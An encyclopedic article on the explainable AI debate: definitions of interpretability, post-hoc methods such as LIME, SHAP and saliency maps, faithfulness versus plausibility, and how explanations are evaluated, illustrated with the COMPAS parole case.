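# The dispute within explainable AI over definitions, rigor and post-hoc explanation

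## The explanation methods that came under criticism

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for what a trained model does. The model usually takes in a picture, a text or facts about a person and returns a prediction, such as that the picture shows a husky, the review is negative or the person is at high risk of reoffending. Between 2016 and 2021, a number of researchers in the field came to doubt that its methods gave reasons at all. Some complained that nobody had settled what an explanation had to achieve. Others showed that popular methods could produce explanations with little connection to the model, or could make a discriminatory model look harmless.

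### A parole score

In July 2016, New York's parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had spent twenty-six years in prison for his part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but the board cited his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct." The lawyer Rebecca Wexler reports in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) that neither Rodríguez nor the board knew how the software had calculated the score, because the company that sells it treats the calculation as a trade secret.

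Rodríguez still worked out part of how his score was calculated. An evaluator had ticked "yes" on question 19, which asks whether the prisoner appears to have notable disciplinary issues. Other inmates showed him their score sheets, and one differed from his only on that question. Then an evaluator reassessed another man and changed only that answer from yes to no, and the man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Nobody corrected Rodríguez's score, but the board granted him parole after another hearing in January 2017.

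An explanation was supposed to make this kind of investigation unnecessary. If the score had come with a note that question 19 accounted for most of it, Rodríguez could have contested the answer and the board could have discounted it.

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), sells it to courts, jails and prisons across the United States. COMPAS calculates scores for risk and for needs such as drug treatment from a 137-item questionnaire, which defendants answer or staff fill in from records. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those items are used for the needs scores and not for the risk score.

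COMPAS became famous in May 2016 through ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation of scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5 percent of white defendants. Northpointe rejected the analysis, and a rejoinder in a federal courts journal, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, blamed its findings on faulty statistics. ProPublica had obtained scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, as described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and researchers have used the dataset ever since to test both models and explanations. The software is still around, and in 2026 researchers were checking its accuracy at a New Mexico jail, in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*.

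### Black boxes, surrogates and models people can read

COMPAS is a black-box model because its owner keeps it secret, though its arithmetic may be simple. Other models are black boxes even to the people who built them, because there is too much arithmetic to follow. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier, which has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to label one picture. Publishing all of them would describe the model completely but help almost nobody understand it.

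One way to make a model understandable is to build an inherently interpretable one, whose form is restricted so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a score that adds a few points for each previous conviction. The other way is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its behavior that a separate method produces after training. This account is often a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one, such as a decision tree that mimics a neural network.

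A surrogate can approximate the whole model or only its behavior on cases similar to a given one. Rodríguez wanted to know about his own score, while a state buying the software would want to know how it treats everyone. A feature that hardly matters across the population may decide a particular case, and the reverse also happens, so an accurate explanation of one person's score can be misleading about the model as a whole.

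### LIME, with numbers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, the best-known method for explaining single predictions. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only requires sending inputs to the black box and reading its predictions, without access to its internal workings.

The procedure alters the input many times, gets the black box's prediction for each altered copy, weights each copy by how close it is to the original, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. It alters text by deleting words, images by graying out patches, and tables of numbers by adding random noise.

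In an invented example, a risk model takes two inputs, previous convictions and age, and gives a 30-year-old with two convictions a risk of 0.50. A difference of one conviction or ten years of age counts as one unit of distance D. LIME usually weights a point at distance D by exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighborhood and σ² is 2 here.

| Copy of the input | Black box's prediction | Distance | Weight |
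|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convictions, age 30 (original) | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 convictions, age 30 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 conviction, age 30 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 convictions, age 40 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 convictions, age 20 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 6 convictions, age 30 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.0003 |

LIME now looks for the linear formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors against the second column. The answer, rounded, is:

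risk ≈ 0.50 + 0.10 × (convictions − 2) − 0.005 × (age − 30)

So for people similar to this person, one more conviction raises the predicted risk by 0.10, and ten more years of age lower it by 0.05. These two numbers are the explanation. They form a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the prediction.

The last row of the table shows why the weights are needed. The risk this model predicts levels off after three convictions. Without the weights, the distant copy counts as much as the others, and the estimated effect of a conviction shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.035. Neither figure is wrong, because they describe neighborhoods of different sizes, and the user chooses the size. The weighted formula is also inaccurate far from the case being explained. For someone with six convictions, it gives a risk of 0.90, while the black box gives 0.60.

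In practice, LIME uses thousands of altered copies and many more features, but it keeps only a handful of the features so that people can read the result.

LIME worked well in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94 percent on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. Its accuracy was only 57.3 percent on web pages about the same two subjects. In another experiment, they deliberately built a bad classifier that labeled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow in the picture. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted this classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards.

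These are real successes, but the fault was crude, and people could recognize it as soon as they saw the explanation. The paper's direct test of accuracy was similarly limited. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of the important features, but on models simple enough for the researchers to know which features those were. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged some of the problems to come. If the black box curves sharply even close to the case in question, no linear formula will describe it well.

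### SHAP, saliency maps and written rationales

SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to the gap between a model's prediction for a particular person and its average prediction, which is the best guess about a person about whom nothing is known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveal the person's features one at a time and credit each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. The order usually affects the credit, so SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. The scores add up exactly to the gap, which LIME's usual settings don't guarantee. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if the weights take one specific form.

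For images, the standard explanation is a saliency map, a picture of the pixels that mattered. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made theirs from the gradient. A classifier gives the image a score for, say, "dog", and the gradient measures how fast that score would change if any one pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. Bright spots on the map are pixels where a small change would move the score most. Like LIME, the method relies on a linear approximation around one input, but it requires access to the network's internals. The map shows sensitivity to small changes, but viewers who see a dog lit up on it tend to conclude that the network recognized the dog.

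A rationale explains a prediction in words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trained two networks together on beer reviews. One selects a few words from the review, and the other predicts the rating from those words alone. Training rewards selections that are short, form continuous phrases and are enough to predict the right rating. For a five-star rating on appearance, the system should pick out "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". On that aspect, 96 percent of the words it selected came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. The selected words are the predicting network's only evidence, but they don't explain why the selecting network chose them, since that network reads the whole review and is itself a black box.

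Other systems write new text instead. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a model to write sentences explaining why a photographed bird belongs to its species, using features that are visible in the picture and distinctive of the species. Such a sentence can describe the bird accurately without explaining how the classifier recognized it.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

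Most of the dispute involves that gap, and three terms help describe it. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same prediction as the model it explains. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that plausibility has nothing to do with faithfulness.

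A hypothetical risk model gives one point for each previous conviction and, because of an accident in its training data, two more if staff filled in the form on a Monday. A score of three or more means high risk. Here are three explanations a judge might get.

- "High risk, because the case file is over forty pages long." Long files go with many convictions, so suppose this rule matches the model in 90 cases out of 100. It has high fidelity. But the model never sees the length of the file, and the judge finds the reason silly.
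- "The Monday form added two points." This is faithful, since it correctly describes part of the calculation. The judge finds it sillier still, and as a rule on its own ("Monday means high risk") it would often disagree with the model.
- "The defendant's friends take drugs." The judge nods. The model has no information about friends, and a rule built on them would match its predictions poorly.

Some researchers would not accept the Monday case as it stands. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that many researchers use fidelity as a test of faithfulness, on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. By that standard, an explanation that predicts badly is unfaithful. The Monday explanation counts as faithful only if faithfulness comes in degrees and partly true explanations get some credit.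 Jacovi and Goldberg want a graded measure because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and a critic can always find an input where the omission shows.

They worry much more about plausibility. A judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a risk score and takes it for the model's reasoning may be in the worst position of all. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, but they would learn nothing about what the model relied on.

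### Why demand rose around 2016

Deep neural networks had by then taken over image recognition and were spreading through language processing, so the most accurate models were often the hardest to understand. The public controversy came from COMPAS. Two months after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's highest court decided *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the appeal of a man whose sentencing judge had cited his COMPAS score. The justices allowed judges to keep consulting COMPAS even though the algorithm stayed secret, subject to "limitations and cautions", as the Wisconsin State Public Defender summarized them in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

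The same year, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which some read as creating a right to explanation, though lawyers still argue about that. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also started a funding program for explainable AI. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) credit the program with making post-hoc methods mainstream, but blame it for making inherently interpretable models an afterthought.

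### The main critical papers, 2016 to 2021

Some of these circulated as drafts well before formal publication.

- **2016:** Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, on the muddle of meanings behind the word.
- **2017:** Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, on how to test explanations. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, on what the social sciences already knew.
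- **2018:** Julius Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Cynthia Rudin's case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, which reached a journal in 2019.
- **2019:** Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation*, with a reply the same year from Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues' *Fairwashing*.
- **2020:** Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, on hiding a racist model from both methods. Indra Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues' *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on faithfulness.
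- **2021:** Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a set of experiments with people that had circulated since 2018. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues' *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*.

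## What interpretability was supposed to mean

In the mid-2010s, machine learning researchers regularly claimed that their models were interpretable, but few explained what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that the word had no settled meaning and that claims about interpretability therefore had a "quasi-scientific character". Researchers gave such different reasons for wanting interpretability, and described it so differently, that he rejected the other possibility he considered, that everybody agreed on a definition but nobody had written it down. He argued from examples and did not count papers.

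*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) notes that Kodratoff had already called interpretability ill-defined in 1994 and asked researchers to find an objective definition.

### Five things people wanted

Researchers usually score a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers. Anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something this score doesn't measure. Lipton found five such aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

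Trust in a model can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model will predict well, a good test score is enough and nobody needs an interpretation. It may only mean feeling at ease with the model. Or it may mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by handing control to a model that fails only where they would fail too, but a model with the same error rate that fails on cases people find easy still needs a supervisor.

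Researchers interested in causality hoped that models trained only to find associations would offer clues about the world, such as what causes lung cancer. Transferability is whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

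The most modest aim is informativeness, which means giving people useful information beyond the model's output. A student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper can do little with only the name of a conference. Likewise, a doctor may get more from a diagnosis if the system also shows similar past cases, even if they don't explain how the model works.

People want assurance that a reoffending score is fair and does not discriminate by race, which accuracy figures cannot give them. Lipton added that people must be able to contest a decision. An explanation helps them do that only if it makes claims that could be false and somebody will change the decision if they are. Glenn Rodríguez could dispute the answer to question 19, but he never got his score corrected.

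### A linear model against a small neural network

Lipton distinguished three ways a model can be transparent. It is simulatable if a person can take the input and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning in plain words, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150". It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance by proving that it always reaches a unique solution.

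Lipton disputed the common assumption that linear models were interpretable and neural networks were not. An example with made-up sizes shows why. A linear model with 10,000 inputs needs 10,000 multiplications for one prediction, which would take a person working by hand about fourteen hours at five seconds each. A neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eight weights and three added constants, so the same person could compute its prediction in about a minute.

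Decision trees have a similar problem. A full tree twenty levels deep contains more than a million questions, too many for anyone to take in, but a single prediction is easy to follow because it uses only twenty of them. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a prediction.

Comparing a huge linear model with a tiny network shows that a model's type does not by itself determine whether it is interpretable, although the concern was about much larger networks. Lipton also argued, more practically, that to match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that engineers have combined and transformed until they mean little to a reader. The network can use raw inputs that people at least recognize, though its hidden units may have no plain meaning either.

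Even with simple inputs, people can misread a linear model. Lipton pointed out that the weight for flu vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also knows about things like old age. These invented figures show how that happens:

| | Vaccinated | Of these, caught flu | Unvaccinated | Of these, caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 200 | 4 | 800 | 40 |
| Old | 800 | 96 | 200 | 40 |
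| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 80 |

Vaccination lowers the risk of flu for both young and old people. But old people are more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to catch flu, so flu is more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people overall. A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +0.02. Adding age group as a second input changes that weight to −0.055. Anyone can follow either model's calculation from start to finish, but a reader of the simpler model could still conclude that vaccines cause flu.

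Linear models do win on algorithmic transparency. Human beings, Lipton remarked, fail on that and on the other two.

### Explanations that please

Lipton listed four kinds of post-hoc explanation: written text, visualizations, local explanations such as saliency maps and LIME, and examples of cases that the model treats as similar. He saw value in them because they leave the black-box model unchanged and so don't reduce its accuracy. They also resemble the way people explain their own decisions, which may be a different process from the one they used to decide.

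Lipton objected that researchers had no standard for judging whether an explanation was correct. One group, for example, had trained one model to choose actions and another to explain them. The explaining model learned to imitate what human players had said about their own play, so its output could sound right without describing the other model's decisions. In the 2018 journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he added that people mostly used LIME on models with gradients, even though its advantage over saliency maps was that it worked on models without them. For models with gradients, he found it unclear what LIME offered beyond a noisy estimate of the gradient. LIME's result also depends on settings such as how the user divides up the image, and without a defined objective nobody can say which settings are right.

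Lipton's sharpest warning was about explanations designed to satisfy people. Developers who keep whatever explanations users like may unintentionally end up with a system that gives plausible but misleading ones. He compared this to college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. The analogy makes the danger believable, but Lipton had no case of developers producing such a system, and other researchers built one only later.

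A year later, Lipton (2017) criticized the field's usual justification in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, whose title comes from an invented speech by a researcher who wants interpretable models because doctors demand them. Lipton wanted to know what the doctors would not accept, and complained that few researchers had asked them. In Lipton's words, the field had "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". Some demands might also be impossible to meet. If loan applicants want the decision-maker to understand what a loan is, no explanation method will help, because the model has no such understanding.

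Lipton was just as impatient with people who dismissed interpretability research because human decisions are not interpretable either. He pointed out that everyone at the conference could explain how submitting a paper was supposed to lead to a trip to California. People can often explain what in the world their predictions depend on, even though their reasoning is rarely simple. A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but it provides no such explanation.

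### Doing without the concept

If the word is this unclear, and people want interpretability only as a means to other ends, researchers could drop it and pursue those ends. The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes roughly this case in *Against Interpretability* (2020).

Krishnan first argues that nobody can judge a technical definition of interpretability without a prior idea of what it should capture. Without one, there is nothing to check a proposal against, such as the proposal that an interpretable model is one with few parameters. She also argues that people confuse the cause of an output with its justification. She compares giving a causal account of a network to answering a request for reasons by describing how one's neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri 2021, a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*).

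Krishnan also argues that people who complain about black boxes usually want decisions that are justified or free of discrimination, and that there may be several ways to get those. Researchers who treat interpretability as the problem therefore mistake one possible solution for the problem.

The COMPAS case partly supports Krishnan. ProPublica found the gap in error rates between black and white defendants without knowing the formula. But error rates would not have helped Rodríguez, who needed to know which answer had raised his own score. The pneumonia model is a harder case for her. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed that people with asthma died less often. A trial could have revealed the mistake without anyone examining what the model had learned, but it would have harmed patients. So whether interpretability is dispensable depends on the aim and on the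 drawbacks of the alternatives. Krishnan says that she has made no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### Two attempts at a definition

Others tried to define the word more clearly. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed defining it as the ability to explain or present something to a person in understandable terms, while Rudin held that the definition must vary with the domain. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) instead defined the activity, as using machine learning models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

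They also separate two kinds of accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned. "Vaccination raises the predicted risk by 0.02" describes the simpler flu model perfectly but is misleading about vaccines. The fault is in the model, so a better explanation method could not remove it. The definition is weak because it relies on "insight", which is about as vague as "interpretability". Knowledge about relationships in data is also more obviously what a geneticist wants than what a prisoner contesting a score does.

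Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, start from the philosophy of science. On one classic account, explaining something means deducing it from laws and particular facts. By that standard, they argue, neural networks are already explainable. More complexity makes the deduction longer and harder to follow, but it remains a deduction. People who call accurate models less explainable should instead say that the explanations are harder to understand. Interpretation is then something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. It can cover all or part of the original explanation, hold globally or locally, and preserve the explanation's structure or approximate it. LIME would count as local and approximate.

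They find Krishnan's point about other solutions compelling, but deny that it is a reason to stop defining the word. Their definition has the odd consequence that a printout of ResNet's 50 million parameters could form part of a perfectly good explanation. They accept this because they think many calls for explainable AI are really calls for understandable explanations. This clarifies the terms but doesn't settle what counts as understandable, which is difficult because it depends on the reader.

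Neither definition became standard. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable.

### Does a science need a single definition?

The lack of an agreed definition makes a field quasi-scientific only if individual researchers also fail to say what they mean. Biologists have never agreed on what a species is, but biology is still a science. A biologist who counts species can state the criterion, and others can repeat the count. Researchers who call their model interpretable without saying what they mean have made a claim that can hardly be wrong. They could instead claim that a nurse can work out the score by hand in under a minute, which others could check with a stopwatch.

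Lipton proposes that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a specific definition. If the claim is about transparency, they can show directly that the model meets the definition. If it is about post-hoc explanations, they should state an objective and produce evidence that the explanations achieve it. Sheh and Monteath (2026) show how much the objective matters in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*. They think the user of a service robot that does something surprising may be content with a plausible story that fits the robot's behavior, but an accident investigator needs the true reason.

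Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent. Only 11 percent of the papers formally defined what explainability was meant to achieve, while 77 percent proposed a new method. The other papers may still have had a purpose, since an author can state one in ordinary words, and 76 percent demonstrated or discussed a practical effect.

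Building methods before theory can reasonably be defended, since deep learning grew that way and its theory is still catching up. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see they were making progress because their models' predictions kept improving, whereas explanation researchers have no such signal. This lack seems more damaging than the missing definition, because a field can do without an agreed definition for a long time if its members can tell when a method has failed.

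Stating a purpose may also not be enough. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks where success would help with some ultimate goal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a test task justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out other inner workings that would pass the test but fail at the goal. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlights would pass a test of whether users notice the model's errors, but they would be useless for finding racial bias.

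### Definitions from 2026

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call interpretability research "ill-posed" because existing definitions give no way to test for interpretability or design for it. Their first condition for interpretability is a precise version of simulatability. Someone translates an input into the user's terms, and the user predicts the output. The model also computes an output from the original input, and someone translates that output into the user's terms. The model meets the condition if the two results match for every input.

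There are 2^100 possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, so nobody could check this case by case even for images that small. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require the model to discard whatever is irrelevant to the task. In addition, its concepts must match the user's, and its form must be one the user can reason about. The claim that these four conditions are enough is a hypothesis. The conditions also apply only to a given user. Barbiero and colleagues take that user's ways of reasoning as known, but finding them out would take experiments.

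*GFGE* (2026) instead offers separate definitions for the interpretability of data, models and explanations, for the explainability of a result, and for post-hoc interpretability. Meeting these definitions does not guarantee fidelity or any benefit to users.

In the most ambitious proposal, *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that the causal model of a system is the ground truth for explaining it, the correct explanation to compare the others with. Many researchers blame their disagreements on the lack of such a ground truth. A causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation for how each depends on its causes, and probabilities for outside influences. For the imaginary risk model that penalizes Monday forms, the central equation is that the score equals the number of convictions, plus two on a Monday. With that equation, anyone can work out what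 a defendant would have scored on a Tuesday.

Karimi reduces explainable AI to six questions. Two are about what shapes the data, two are about how the model works, and two are about why the model made a decision and what would have changed that decision. An answer is accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. Karimi proves that, under standard assumptions such as no hidden common causes, the true causal model is enough to answer all six. Anyone using a different model will get at least one wrong.

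The theorems depend heavily on their setup. The true model gives the right answers because Karimi defines its answers as the right ones. To prove that no other model will do, he assumes that any two models differ in their answers to at least one of the six questions, which is most of the conclusion. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and calls it a "normative ideal", a target that researchers can approach without reaching. He admits that it replaces one hard problem with another, because even unlimited data often fit several causal models equally well.

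The difficulty with a neural network is different, because its developers have the complete causal model of the computation, including every weight, but cannot understand it. Karimi wants researchers to group the details into concepts that suit a particular audience. He accepts that the amount of causal detail needed depends on what that audience is trying to do, so even this approach requires someone to state a purpose.

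Afroogh and many coauthors, including Karimi, blame two conceptual confusions for much of the field's trouble. One is between levels of explanation. Researchers produce an explanation at the level of the algorithm, and users read it as if the system had beliefs and reasons. The other is between correlation and causation, and it gets worse when people take facts about the model for facts about the world. If LIME marks age as important in a loan decision, a reader may infer that age affects repayment. But the model may use age only to correct its other inputs, and age may have no relation to repayment.

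Afroogh and colleagues are ambivalent about whether this makes the field unscientific. They argue that explainable AI is not pseudoscience because a scientific field cannot by definition consist of pseudoscientific accounts, but a definition cannot show how researchers in this field behave. They also write that passing off patterns inside a model as explanations of the world "degrades XAI to resemble pseudo-science".

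Their case against post-hoc explanation has a similar weakness. They define a black box so that it stops being one once a second model captures it completely. By this definition, every post-hoc explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and no experiment could show otherwise. Conceptual analysis is good for catching bad inferences, such as from "linear" to "interpretable" or from "important to the model" to "important in the world". But somebody has to measure how far a saliency map departs from the network it is supposed to explain, and whether it helps a doctor make better decisions.

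## How explanations should be tested, and how rarely they were

By 2017, researchers usually justified calling a model interpretable in one of two ways. Some showed that people could do something useful with the model and concluded that it must be interpretable in some way. Others asserted that a whole type of model, such as rule lists, was interpretable, and then worked on building better models of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticized both approaches for relying heavily on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it".

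They thought the notion was reasonable, because people are the ones who have to understand an explanation, and one that strikes them as clear has passed a first test. But first impressions can't settle whether a list of forty rules is as interpretable as a list of four, or whether a model that uses five features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with five typical past cases. First impressions also can't settle whether a nurse with one minute needs the same explanation as a scientist with a week.

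### What a test score leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that many systems need no explanation, such as software that sorts mail by postal code, selects advertisements or keeps aircraft from colliding. In such cases, either mistakes do little harm, or people have studied and used the system long enough to trust it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified, meaning that the designers could not write down everything they wanted from the system.

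Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A system that combines readings from several sensors may produce an uncertain estimate of a missile's position, but it can calculate that uncertainty, and engineers can plan around it. A medical system that chooses treatments to control cholesterol is incomplete if its designers forgot to consider whether patients will keep taking the drugs. It may then recommend a treatment that few patients stick to. Its cholesterol predictions could be precise and its error bars accurate without revealing the omission. A doctor who sees which factors the system considered might notice that this one is missing.

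Safety raises the same problem, because nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. Fairness raises it too, because a lender may want fair decisions but be unable to reduce fairness to a formula, or may not foresee a particular bias. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is another case, because a hospital deciding whom to treat needed to know who would die without treatment.

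This argument establishes a need but doesn't show that explanations meet it. An explanation exposes a gap only if it describes the model correctly and the reader recognizes what is missing, and researchers can test both conditions.

### Testing a diagnosis aid

Suppose a hospital has a simple diagnosis aid that flags pneumonia when a patient has at least four points. Its explanation lists three points for low blood oxygen, two for fever and one for a cough.

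The most direct test is what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For example, some doctors diagnose patients using a diagnostic aid's verdict and explanation, others use the verdict alone, and researchers count the mistakes in each group. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by human colleagues, which is a tougher standard than no explanation. Such experiments are slow and doctors are expensive, so researchers may have to test only part of the task.

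Human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary people instead of the doctors, and a simpler task that keeps the essential features of diagnosis. Volunteers might apply the point system to an invented disease. Researchers can recruit more people this way and change one thing at a time, such as how much time the volunteers get to read.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several designs for these experiments. In a forced choice, volunteers see two explanations, perhaps the three-line list and a twelve-line one, and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they get the explanation and a new patient and have to predict the aid's output. A patient with a fever and a cough has three points, so the correct answer is "no pneumonia", even if the patient actually has it. In counterfactual simulation, volunteers also see the output and have to say what would change it. Low blood oxygen would raise this patient's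 total to six, and the aid would flag pneumonia.

Forced choice measures little more than plausibility. The simulation tasks have right answers, so a pleasant but uninformative explanation should fail them. But none of these designs establishes faithfulness. A test on doctors does not either, because an unfaithful explanation, such as Jacovi and Goldberg's highlights, could still help them make fewer mistakes.

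The cheapest option, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. Researchers choose a measurable property as a proxy for quality and have a computer measure it. A common proxy is sparsity, the number of features an explanation or model uses, where fewer is supposed to be better. The aid's explanation uses three features, so it scores better on sparsity than one that uses twelve.

### When a proxy counts as evidence

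Sparsity counts in an explanation's favor only where shorter explanations help people, since an explanation that lists nothing is the sparsest possible. Computation on the model alone can't show where they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider proxies such as sparsity most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. They also accept proxies when a method is immature or when experiments would be unethical.

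The answer may also depend on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know. Cutting the diagnosis aid's explanation from twelve findings to three might help volunteers simulate it but also remove the finding that would have alerted a doctor to a mistake.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared sparsity and six other proxies with people's ratings. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the prediction, for instance that the model would have called a mushroom edible if it had not smelled of fish. The researchers collected ratings from 167 people for 85 such explanations, about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, on qualities such as understandability, plausibility and sufficient detail. The proxies generally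 correlated weakly with the ratings, and the correlations varied between datasets. Combining several proxies did not reliably predict the ratings any better.

With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. It also measured people's opinions of the explanations, not how well they could use them. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured performance in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* and found that automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with how well people and AI classified images together. Simplified tasks are not a safe substitute for real ones either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that results from tasks where people predicted an AI's decisions did not carry over to tasks where they made decisions with its help.

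Some researchers reasonably want to keep people out of the evaluation. User studies, they argue, favor simple explanations that match users' expectations and penalize methods that describe the network more accurately. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) report this objection in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*.

The objection is right about faithfulness, because nobody can establish that by asking users. But it fails for sparsity, which is a proxy for how easily people understand something.

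### Researchers explaining their own results

Machine learning researchers could be just as relaxed about explaining why their own systems worked. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that papers often presented speculation as explanation. One example is batch normalization, a popular technique for training neural networks. Its inventors claimed that it helps by reducing shifts in the distribution of a network's internal signals during training, but they never specified how to measure those shifts. Other researchers repeated this explanation as well-known fact, although some later work suggested it might be wrong.

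Lipton and Steinhardt said they had made the same mistake themselves. Steinhardt had written that data with many irrelevant features gives attackers more room to construct attacks, but he had run no experiment on the effect of the number of features. The two recommended that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or get a system working.

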